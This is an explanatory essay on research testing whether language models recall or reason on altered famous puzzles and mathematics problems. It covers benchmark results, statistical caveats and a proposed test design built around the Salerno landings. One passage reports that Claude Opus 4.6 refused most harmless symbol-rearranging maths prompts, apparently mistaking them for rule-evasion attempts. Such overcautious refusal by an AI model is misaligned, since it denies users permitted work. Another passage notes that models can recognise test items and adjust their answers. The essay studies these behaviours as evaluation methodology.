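Knights and Knaves puzzles come in endless versions, but some logic puzzles are famous for one solution. Beyer and Reed (2025) studied two of these, the Einstein puzzle and the Zebra puzzle, in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*. Both describe five houses in a row. Each house has a different colour, and each resident has a different nationality, drink, brand of tobacco and pet. The solver uses about 15 clues, such as "the Brit lives in the red house", to fill in a five-by-five grid. Many websites give the full solution.

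To build their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, Beyer and Reed turned each clue into a formula such as A = B and then substituted new words for the letters. In the mildest versions they replaced one row of the grid, for example drinks with hobbies, and in the strongest they replaced all five. Other versions kept the categories but changed every item in them, so yellow might become azure. Each puzzle has 19 variants, all with the same logic as the original. The score is the share of cells the model fills in correctly, and a model that arranged every row at random would score 0.2 on average.

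GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. Their scores fell as Beyer and Reed replaced more of the puzzle's five rows, and were close to chance when all five were new. DeepSeek-R1 still did well with two new rows, but its scores also fell when more were replaced.

Recall still helps when only some rows are replaced, because the unchanged rows keep their old answers. If only the drinks become hobbies, the Norwegian still lives in the first house and that house is still yellow. A model that recited the old solution and guessed the new rows would score 0.84 with one row replaced, 0.68 with two and 0.2 with all five. R1's mistakes fit this explanation, since in the partly changed puzzles it filled in the old rows perfectly and made errors in the new ones.

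The puzzle's original wording seems to have mattered less than its vocabulary. Most models did better on the Zebra puzzle after Beyer and Reed rewrote its clues in simple, uniform sentences but kept the same colours, drinks and pets. They suggest that the passive sentences in the original may have caused difficulty.

Their rewriting also introduced an ambiguity. In the original Zebra puzzle, the green house is immediately to the right of the ivory one, but the new version leaves out "immediately". If "to the right" can mean anywhere to the right, the puzzle has more than one solution. For example, the Norwegian could live in an ivory house at one end of the row and the Japanese resident in a green house at the other. The new vocabulary prevents a model from recognising the puzzle and resolving the ambiguity from memory. Beyer and Reed found that the GPT models often interpreted such clues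 too loosely, and they counted this as an error. Unclear clues may therefore account for some of the decline, though a careful solver should still score well above chance with either reading.

Beyer and Reed also tested six open models on newly generated puzzles. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, filled in only 34% of the cells correctly when the grid had five rows and five columns. Open models did about as well on the disguised famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size, so the disguise appears to have removed most of the benefit of having seen the original. But there were only two famous puzzles and three versions of each disguise, so a single result can shift an average. For example, R1's average on the Einstein puzzle with new items in the old categories was well above chance, but it came from one good result and two poor ones.

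### Changing only the numbers in a family riddle

Some models fail even when the story stays the same and only the numbers change. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a riddle called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has some number of brothers and some number of sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister.

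The researchers tried four combinations of small numbers and asked each version at least 30 times. Every version requires the same reasoning, but GPT-4's accuracy ranged from almost zero on one combination to almost 100% on another. Averages over the four combinations hide this variation. GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models that don't reason at length before answering averaged below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

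To find out whether the models misunderstood family relationships or couldn't add, the team asked easier questions about the same siblings: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the riddle. Models that had failed the riddle did well on these questions, and the swings in their performance mostly disappeared.

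Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same structure each time. This is a weakness in reasoning but not direct evidence of recall, because a model could be just as erratic on a riddle it had never encountered. The evidence for recall comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a month after the riddle appeared online. It was almost always right on the original riddle and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but its accuracy collapsed on a similar version with both Alice and Bob, which the team hadn't yet published.

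The team suspects that the riddle had leaked into Claude's training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original riddle. Its accuracy on the original rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most combinations, but it still did badly on the version with Alice and Bob. Leaked examples could therefore produce Claude's results, but the test doesn't establish that they did. A month is very little time for new text to reach a model's training data, although Claude might have learned from older riddles about siblings.

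Because of this risk, the team tested models that reason at length on three other versions. One replaces the siblings with friends, and the other two add more relatives or circles of colleagues. Most of the reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters averaged between 30% and 60% across the three versions, while the largest conventional models averaged well below 20%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and their scores varied little, though the team can't rule out that these two models were trained on similar problems.

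The table compares several reasoning models on the version about friends and on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. The last four are smaller models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MATH-500 | Riddle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
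| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning at length therefore improved accuracy but didn't make it stable, as DeepSeek-R1 still did well with some numbers and badly with others. The 0.3% for R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B is odd, since a much smaller model of the same family scored 10.7%. The larger model may have misread the question the same way each time. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their riddles are not very diverse, so a few quirks of wording could affect many of the results.

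### The muddy children

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (*Beyond Memorization*, 2026) changed a puzzle's story and its logical structure separately to see which change models could handle. They started from the muddy children puzzle, a standard example in dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how people's knowledge changes as they receive information, including information about what others know.

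In the simplest version, a boy and a girl have been playing outside. The girl has mud on her forehead and the boy doesn't. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks them, in repeated rounds, whether each knows if their own forehead is muddy.

The girl sees a clean forehead, so the mud must be on her own. In the first round she answers that she knows. The boy sees mud on her forehead and can't tell whether he has some too. After hearing her answer, he knows in the second round that he is clean, because if he had been muddy, she would have seen the mud and been as unsure as he was.

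If both children are muddy, neither knows in the first round. Each can then reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have known at once, so in the second round both know that they are muddy. The same argument shows that in a larger group, if *k* children are muddy and the father has announced that at least *q* are, the muddy children know in round *k* − *q* + 1 and the clean ones know a round later. For example, if three children are muddy and he has announced that at least one is, the muddy children know in round three. A model that has learned this formula can use it whenever every child sees all the others.

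### Familiar and new stories, full and partial views

Gabay and colleagues used three familiar stories: the muddy children, wise men who can't see the colour of their own hats, and islanders who don't know their own eye colour. They also wrote four new ones. In one, a coach gives each gymnast a list of the others who have reached the final, then announces that at least a certain number of the gymnasts have reached it.

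Each story comes in two logical forms. With a full view, everybody can see everyone else's status but not their own. With a partial view, a random table determines who can see whom, and the formula no longer works. The solver has to list every combination that fits the announcement and then, after each round, remove those in which people would have answered differently. Each of the seven stories has 100 puzzles in each form, for a total of 1,400. Every story uses the same logical problems, so a difference in results between stories can't come from the logic.

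Each puzzle has ten characters, and the model plays one of them. The researchers tell it what its character can see and how everyone has answered so far, and it replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They ask only about the first round in which the character can work out the answer, so "I don't know" is always wrong.

The table shows the average of two F1 scores, one for puzzles whose answer is "yes" and one for puzzles whose answer is "no". A perfect model would score 1, and a model that guessed at random would score about 0.5.

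| Model | Full view, familiar story | Full view, new story | Partial view, familiar story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

With a full view, all four models handled the new stories almost as well as the familiar ones. They did much better than GPT-4o, which scored near chance on the disguised Einstein puzzle, and Gabay and colleagues see this as a sign that newer models tolerate superficial changes. With a partial view, every model did far worse, even on the stories it presumably knew from training.

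The table shows only four of the nine models tested. The other five, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got between 46% and 52% of the familiar muddy children puzzles right with a full view. This was no better than guessing "yes" or "no", so Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The prompt probably contributed to the low scores, because it asked for the answer before the explanation. The four models in the table normally reason before they write an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 can do so in thinking mode, but Gabay and colleagues don't mention turning it on.

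A model could also get all 100 full-view puzzles right with a shortcut that needs no formula or counting. The question always concerns the first round in which the character can know, so the answer is "yes" if nobody has known so far and "no" if the muddy children already have. Perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can follow the full argument about what each child knows.

### GPT-5's better results on new stories

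With a partial view, GPT-5 scored 0.34 on the familiar stories and 0.56 on the new ones. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the familiar stories led it to recall a solution that no longer applied. This would be another case of recall lowering a score, as with the model that still mentions the horse called Friday. GPT-5 nano scored higher on the familiar stories, perhaps because it depended more on recognising the story.

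A detail of the partial-view puzzles makes the explanation for GPT-5 more plausible. The random tables never let the model's own character see itself, but they can let other characters do so. In the printed example, children 4, 5, 6 and 7 can see their own foreheads, and these four know their status in the first round. A model that relies on recall of the original puzzle may treat every child as unable to do this, and so misinterpret the first round of answers. That mistake would be less natural with gymnasts reading lists of results.

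The scores don't show how well GPT-5 reasoned about the new stories, however. It could have reached 0.56 by guessing "yes" or "no" almost every time, or by solving about two fifths of the puzzles and answering "I don't know" to the rest. The second would be a much better performance. GPT-5 nano's 0.08 is so far below guessing that it must often have answered "I don't know". Some of the difference between stories may therefore come from how often a model gives a definite answer. A count of the three possible replies for each story would show whether it does.

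### Memorisation as the limiting case of a known pattern

Gabay and colleagues use these results to argue that the usual contrast between memorisation and reasoning is too coarse. They propose the term *pattern-based reasoning* for when a model recognises a problem as a version of a familiar one and applies the matching solution. Memorisation is then the extreme case, in which the model has seen the exact problem before. They contrast this with epistemic reasoning, in which the model derives the answer from what each person sees and has announced.

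On this view, problems differ in how close they are to what a model has seen. If the text is identical, the model can repeat the old answer. If the names or story have changed, it has to match the new characters to the old ones, and if the numbers have changed too, it has to put them into the formula. If the characters now have only a partial view, the formula no longer fits, and the model has to work from the argument behind it.

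This scheme allows for answers that combine recall and reasoning. A model that remembers the formula *k* − *q* + 1 and inserts the right numbers is doing both, because the method comes from training but the answer changes when the facts change. People solve most problems this way too, and it is a weakness only when the model applies the formula to a problem it doesn't fit. The scheme also helps explain the Knights and Knaves experiments, where models learned a general method while memorising examples of it.

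Its weak point is the unclear boundary between applying a learned pattern and deriving an answer. Listing the possible combinations and crossing out those that conflict with people's answers is itself a textbook method, so a model that solved the partial-view puzzles this way would also be applying something it had learned, though more general. Gabay and colleagues in effect draw the line at the formula, which is a practical choice, but others could draw it elsewhere.

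The other difficulty is that the partial-view puzzles require more work. Gabay and colleagues reply that the same basic procedure solves both forms, so unfamiliarity must be part of the explanation. But a solver who knows the formula can answer a full-view puzzle in one step. The partial-view puzzles all begin with an announcement that at least eight of the ten people have the property, which leaves 56 possible combinations. The solver must then work out who would know what in each combination over several rounds, and a model that fully understood the method could still lose track.

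Easier partial-view puzzles would help separate the two explanations. Gabay and colleagues asked only about the third round, because the first two require little reasoning about what other people have concluded. Those earlier rounds are just as unfamiliar but take much less work. If models failed them too, the missing pattern would be the likely cause, while success would suggest that the length of the calculation was the problem.

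## What a fall in accuracy shows

Models did worse on the partial-view puzzles about muddy children than on the full-view ones. The partial-view puzzles were less familiar and also took longer to work out, so either difference could explain the gap. Most accuracy gaps have several possible causes, including recall. A tester who wants to use the scores to measure the effect of recall has to assume that the other causes have no effect.

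### Estimating recall from three scores

The following calculation is an illustration, not an established method. Suppose a model recalls the correct answers to a share *r* of a set of famous puzzles and solves each of the others with probability *s*. Its accuracy on the originals is

r + (1 − r)s.

After an answer-changing edit, every recalled answer is wrong, so accuracy falls to

(1 − r)s.

In a new setting, the model recognises none of the puzzles and has to solve them all, so its accuracy is *s*. The gap between the first two scores equals *r*, and dividing the edited score by 1 − *r* gives the predicted score in the new setting.

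Malek and colleagues published the three scores needed for this calculation for the 64 logic puzzles whose easy versions they had also rewritten in a new setting. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the two figures the formulas produce.

| Model | Original | Edited | New setting | Implied recall share | Predicted new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 0.17 | 66 |
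| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 0.12 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 0.30 | 51 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 0.13 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 0.11 | 46 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | −0.02 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 0.25 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 0.14 | 62 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 0.27 | 68 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the recall share is 0.72 − 0.55 = 0.17, so the predicted score is 0.55 / 0.83, or 66%, which matches its actual score. For o1, the prediction is nine points too high. For o3, the calculation gives a negative recall share, which is impossible.

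Chance could explain all of these results, including the success. A score on 64 puzzles has a standard error of about six points. o3's negative share comes from a difference of one puzzle, since 73% and 75% of 64 are 47 and 48.

More puzzles wouldn't fix the calculation, though, because its assumptions are doubtful. It treats all three versions as equally hard, but Malek and colleagues deliberately made the edited puzzles easier and then based the rewrites on them. Allowing for that difference gives figures that are at least possible. If o3 solves the easier logic 80% of the time, as its score in the new setting suggests, its edited score implies that recall spoiled about 6% of its answers. Its original score implies that it solved about 71% of the harder originals it didn't recall.

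The calculation also assumes that a model that remembers a puzzle always gives the remembered answer to the edited version. Suppose o1 solves 59% of puzzles in any version when it has to work them out. To score 77% on the originals, it would have to recall about 44% of them, but recall misled it on only about 15% of the edited versions. It would then have noticed roughly two thirds of the edits to puzzles it remembered.

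Both readings use as many unknowns as there are scores, so they were bound to fit. Rewriting the original puzzles in a new setting as well would give a fourth score, showing how hard they are when a model can't recall their answers. Even then, *s* would include some memory, because the model could still remember the solution pattern.

### Counting old answers

A tester can learn more by counting how often a model gives the old answer than by measuring how far its accuracy falls. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted old answers to school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They tested three open models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept only the problems that a model could answer without writing any reasoning, where recall was a serious possibility.

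The researchers then wrote two new versions of each problem. In one, they changed a single number so that the answer should change too. In the other, they changed the wording but kept the numbers and answer. A model that relies on recall should still give the old answer to the first version, and it may fail on the second if its memory depends on the wording. A model that works out the answer should solve both. The table shows the results for English.

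| Model size | Old answer after number change: no reasoning / with reasoning | Correct after rewording: no reasoning / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% / 25% | 70% / 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% / 16% | 86% / 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% / 20% | 81% / 99% |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised the problems but mostly recomputed the answers. Their design supports this better than a plain accuracy gap would, because changing one number hardly affects the difficulty, and the reworded version shows how much rewording alone lowers accuracy.

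The old-answer figures are also upper limits. Each model had ten attempts at each problem, and a single old answer among the ten was enough to count. About 10% of the number changes left the correct answer unchanged, so perhaps half of the 20% for the largest model with reasoning isn't an error. A model can also repeat an old answer because it misread the new number. This may have happened in Swahili, where the smallest model without reasoning gave the old answer to 52% of the changed problems but solved only 45% of the reworded ones. It had presumably seen far less Swahili than English, so poor understanding is a more likely cause than better memory.

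### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Accuracy may fall simply because the altered puzzle is harder than the original. Researchers usually check for this by having people who don't know the puzzle solve both versions, or by having a program search for solutions and count the steps. One of the best-known studies of reasoning in language models had problems because it skipped this check.

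In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued that thinking models fail completely once a problem passes a certain level of complexity. They used puzzles that a tester can make larger without changing the rules, partly to avoid the contamination that affects standard mathematics tests. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, similar to the farmer's river puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three for larger groups.

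Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. It failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, and made an illegal move as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few larger river crossings because they are rare on the web. If so, the difference in results partly reflects recall, although the team chose its puzzles to avoid that problem.

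Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross a river in a boat with three seats, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's paper. Malek and colleagues note that the paper began as a joke, but they accept some of its criticisms.

The criticism about the boat is correct. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves it for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank. It lists every safe arrangement and links those that are one crossing apart. With four of each and two seats, for example, there are 26 safe arrangements, but a solver can reach only 11 of them from the start, and the goal isn't among them. The same limits apply to Apple's puzzle, which uses actors and agents. Wherever there are agents, every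 actor present must have their own agent there, so actors can't outnumber agents. Any solution to Apple's puzzle would therefore also solve the older one. The limit was known by 1998, when the computer scientist John McCarthy published a list of variants. The list, which *LLM+AL* (2025) reproduces, includes the fact that five of each can cross with three seats but six of each can't.

Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the river crossings to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main finding still holds because models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs can cross in a two-seat boat. This is a fair, if limited, reply, because the impossible puzzles invalidated the results for six or more pairs but not the earlier failures.

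But those early failures depended on the model. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, ten times each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-seat boat, and it reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and four seats. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can row across and one pair can row back, and repeating this pattern gets everybody over in 197 trips. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the group never risks breaking a rule. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which extends Apple's puzzles, checked which sizes were solvable and allowed a four-seat boat for groups of up to ten pairs. That avoids impossible puzzles, but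 it makes some of the large ones easier than the small ones.

### Long answers and strict marking

The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was about the length of the solutions. Shojaee and colleagues required a complete list of moves and marked it wrong if it contained a single mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently, it completes *m* moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so a model would need to get each move right 99.7% of the time to solve it half the time. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argues that the collapse in accuracy may be no more than this accumulation of small errors.

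Accumulated errors explain part of the collapse, but probably not all of it. Shojaee and colleagues report that models attempting eight disks typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50. If models made mistakes at a constant rate of about one in every 50 moves, they would also fail about half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of those. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

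Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long, and quotes one whose output gave this reason. But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long list, and it still failed at around eight disks.

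Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This removes the problem of length, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may well have memorised the program.

Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini sometimes declared solvable river crossings impossible when it could only write text. When it could run Python, it solved a crossing with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, after simulating its first plan and finding a mistake. This shows what the model can do with the tools it normally has, but not whether it remembered the search method or devised it.

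A tester can include impossible puzzles as long as "impossible" counts as the right answer and the test also includes solvable puzzles of the same size. Without the solvable puzzles, a model that answers "impossible" every time would get full marks.

None of the experiments in this dispute varied how familiar a puzzle was while keeping its logic and length the same. The experiments are good evidence of how well the models carried out long procedures in 2025, but they provide little evidence of how much of that performance was recall.

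Strict marking may also have affected the scores on the 64 logic puzzles. When people marked all 97 originals by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93.8% right, or all but six, but its 72% on the 64 would mean that it got 18 wrong. Malek and colleagues chose those 64 because a program could mark the answers. The program may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, or the researchers may have run the model again. If the program marked originals and edited versions differently, the recall shares calculated above are wrong, and the neat result for Gemini is a coincidence. People could detect this by checking a sample of the answers the program marked wrong, without knowing which version each came from.

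### Ambiguous questions and suspected typing errors

Removing the trick from a riddle can leave a question with several good answers, and some riddles have several to begin with. *Thinking Inside and Outside the Box* (2016) describes one in which two boys want to cross a river in a boat that holds only one and can't return by itself. The expected answer is that they start on opposite banks. Students suggested that there was a bridge, that the boys could swim, or that somebody on the far side brought the boat back. The author's favourite answer was that they waited for the river to freeze. A marker whose key lists only the expected answer would mark all of these wrong. Testers can ask people who don't know the original to solve an edited item, then either reword it until those people agree on an answer or accept every answer that fits.

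A model may also notice an edit and take it for a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude's reasoning about a two-disk Tower of Hanoi. Claude thought the description of the goal was garbled, probably by a typing error, and assumed the standard goal. It was right, since the instructions also said to move the whole stack. But the same habit would produce a wrong answer if a tester had changed the goal on purpose, even though people who correct an obvious slip in a question aren't reasoning badly.

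As a simple control, a tester can tell the model that the text is exactly as intended and may differ from a familiar version, then compare accuracy with and without this warning. If accuracy recovers with the warning, the model could solve the edited puzzle but had disregarded the edit. The tester can also state the changed detail twice, so that it looks less like a typing error, and afterwards ask about the detail itself, such as which day the cowboy left, to check whether the model read it.

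Models can also recognise an item as part of a test. Collections of edited riddles have been online for years, and a model that has learned about them may look for a change in anything that resembles a famous puzzle. This would narrow the accuracy gap without making the model more careful in ordinary use. It could also lower the score on originals, if the model suspects an edit that isn't there. To make tests harder to recognise, testers can place the decisive question inside an ordinary task, such as checking a colleague's draft, and mix edited items with unedited ones and unrelated requests. It is unclear how much difference this makes for famous puzzles.

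### Scrambled mathematics problems

Some alterations make a text so strange that reading it becomes a separate task. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 14 alterations to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. The alterations include writing words backwards, mixing the text of two problems together letter by letter, replacing words with their opposites, and writing the problem up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to undo each change, and the mathematics stays the same.

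| Model | Average fall in accuracy across the alterations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B | 55% |

The two strongest commercial models held up well, while the accuracy of some open-weight models fell sharply. Claude's fall in accuracy is misleading. According to Golikov and colleagues, Claude refused most prompts that involved rearranging symbols, perhaps because its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to get around its rules. Testers should report refusals separately, because a refusal is a failure to help but isn't evidence of recall or poor mathematics.

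Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning depends too heavily on the usual format of a problem. The details suggest that much of the difficulty was in reading the text. Gemini scored 98% when the text ran left and right along alternate rows, but 65% when the same text ran up and down columns. Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to almost zero. Replacing words lowered accuracy much less than breaking them into letters, which is hard for models because they read text in tokens. The models also had to decode and solve each problem within 32,000 tokens, whereas the open-weight ones were allowed between about 65,000 and 128,000 in another experiment.

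The test is also weak evidence for or against recall. A model that unscrambles the text recovers the original 2024 problem and can then recall the answer if it knows it. GPT-5.4 could therefore have memorised a great deal despite its small loss, while Nemotron's large loss could come from failing to unscramble the text, with no memorisation involved. Asking the models only to write out the unscrambled problem would show how often they failed before reaching any mathematics.

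The same control works for milder alterations. If changing the names in a story or removing identifying details from an account of a battle makes the text read oddly, the tester can make equally odd changes to an unfamiliar story or an invented battle. If the model loses as much accuracy on those, the odd prose is probably the cause.

### How many items a test needs

Famous battles and riddles are scarce, so many of these tests are small. Khan and colleagues criticise Shojaee and colleagues for reporting averages without confidence intervals. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues made only ten attempts per setting, so a model that succeeds half the time will often score anywhere from 30% to 70%.

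When every original has an altered twin, the tester should compare them in pairs. Suppose a model gets *b* items right only in the original version and *c* right only in the altered version, out of *n* pairs. The accuracy gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 64 pairs, *b* = 17 and *c* = 6, the gap is 17 points, the same as Gemini's on the logic puzzles. The standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 31 points. Such a gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, so it would be unwise to rank models by gaps that differ by ten points.

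Repeating each question many times gives a better estimate of how a model handles that question, but it doesn't reduce the more important uncertainty about whether other puzzles would give the same result.

### Is recall a fault?

Experts rely on memory all the time. A lawyer looks for precedents, and an officer studies Salerno to recognise a similar danger on another beach. A model that ignored everything it had read about amphibious landings would be a worse adviser. On this view, it is perverse to lower a model's score for using what it knows, or to hide the names that would let it do so. Users who want to know how the Salerno landings turned out need the model to recall it.

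The case against rewarding recall is that people test a model on Salerno to learn how it would analyse a battle that hasn't happened yet, when it would have no result to remember. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar argument about tools. A teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method, so a student who gets the answer from software has missed the point. The same is true of a student who remembers the answer from last year's paper.

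These positions conflict less than they seem to. A precedent is a different case from the present one, and using it well means noticing how the two differ. Answering a question about Salerno by recalling that the Allies held there involves no comparison. The pattern-based reasoning seen in the muddy children puzzles falls between using a precedent and recalling an answer, and it deserves credit only if the pattern fits. An edited battle is a fair test of whether someone is using precedent properly. An expert who does so will recognise Salerno, see that the defenders have no shells, and change the forecast instead of giving the historical result.

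A test of analysis should therefore allow general knowledge and analogies but not reward already knowing the item's answer. A test of historical knowledge should reward knowing the answer rather than working it out from general knowledge or analogies.

### A low score and the ability to reason

Some of this research draws much broader conclusions than its scores support. Malek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their results suggest language models imitate their training data and don't truly reason. This is now untenable as a general claim about AI. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of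 numbers. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the count of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify step by step.

The systems couldn't have recalled a proof that nobody had found. They must have used techniques from earlier papers, as mathematicians do, but combining them into a new proof that passes a mechanical check is reasoning by any useful definition.

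Claude Opus 4.6 solved only about a third of the edited riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*, and a proof by a later system doesn't change that result. A model can be capable of careful reasoning and still answer a familiar-looking question from memory, especially when it answers at once. The accuracy gap measures how one model, with particular settings, handled one set of questions. A user can take it as a warning that the model may overlook an unusual detail in a familiar case, but it doesn't establish a limit on what AI can work out. The proofs also don't show whether a model that names the winner at Salerno has analysed the battle.

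### A design for Salerno

A tester could combine the methods for one famous battle, Salerno, by using three settings. The first uses the real names and date. The second is the same scenario de-identified, with ratings that preserve the differences between weapons. The third is an invented war between two island states, with new terrain and a new story but the same balance of forces and decisive problem.

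Each of the three settings comes in two versions, making six scenarios. In one version, the facts favour the defenders, as they did in 1943. In the other, the defenders have run out of shells, no ships can support them and the attackers already hold the beach, so the attackers should win. The pair in the new setting shows how hard each version is when the model has no outcome to recall, a comparison that the 64 logic puzzles lack.

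Before testing any model on the scenarios, the tester needs a human baseline. Officers who don't know the battle should read one scenario each and name the likely winner. If they disagree about a scenario, the tester rewrites or drops it. A second group, who know Salerno well, should do the same with the named versions, to show how often human memory causes the same mistake.

The tester next runs recognition probes, in separate sessions so that they don't influence the answers. The model tries to name the battle behind each scenario, including several scenarios based on invented battles as a control. If it names Salerno from the de-identified text, the tester removes more clues and asks the officers to check that the scenario is still solvable.

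For the main test, the model answers each scenario in perhaps 20 fresh sessions, and the tester reports all of them. Half of the prompts state that every detail is intended and may differ from history. The model gives a winner, a probability and the deciding facts. It then answers simple questions about those facts, such as who holds the beach.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest a further check on the written reasoning. If a model's answer depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer. The tester can take an analysis that relies on the defenders' lack of shells, replace the line about the shortage with one in which they have plenty, and ask the model to continue from there. If the conclusion stays the same, that is a sign that the written analysis didn't produce it.

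The table shows what different explanations predict. The defenders should hold in the "real" version and lose in the "reversed" one.

| What the model does | Named, real | Named, reversed | De-identified pair | New-setting pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the outcome and can't analyse the battle | Right | Says the defenders hold | Guesses, unless it recognises the battle | Guesses |
| Can analyse, but memory overrides the facts | Right | Says the defenders hold | Right on both, unless it recognises the battle | Right on both |
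| Follows the facts, whatever it remembers | Right | Right | Right on both | Right on both |
| Expects defenders to win in general | Right | Says the defenders hold | Wrong on the reversed version | Wrong on the reversed version |
| Needs details that de-identification removed | Right | Right | Poor | Right on both |

The first, second and fourth explanations all predict the same mistake on the named pair, but the new-setting pair separates them. If a model gets the named, reversed version wrong only when the prompt lacks the sentence about intended details, it has probably mistaken the edit for an error. If the officers who know Salerno make the same mistake, it is a normal effect of expertise and not a peculiarity of language models.

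In the third row, the model may still have recalled the result when it answered the original. The test can show only that it didn't need to recall it, which is enough for someone who wants advice about a new battle.

Twenty sessions per scenario would show clearly how one model treats Salerno, but not how it treats famous battles in general. Suppose the true accuracy gap is 15 percentage points, and altering the battles changes the model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right in about 30% of them. Detecting that gap four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 100 battles, each with its own altered versions and readers to check them.
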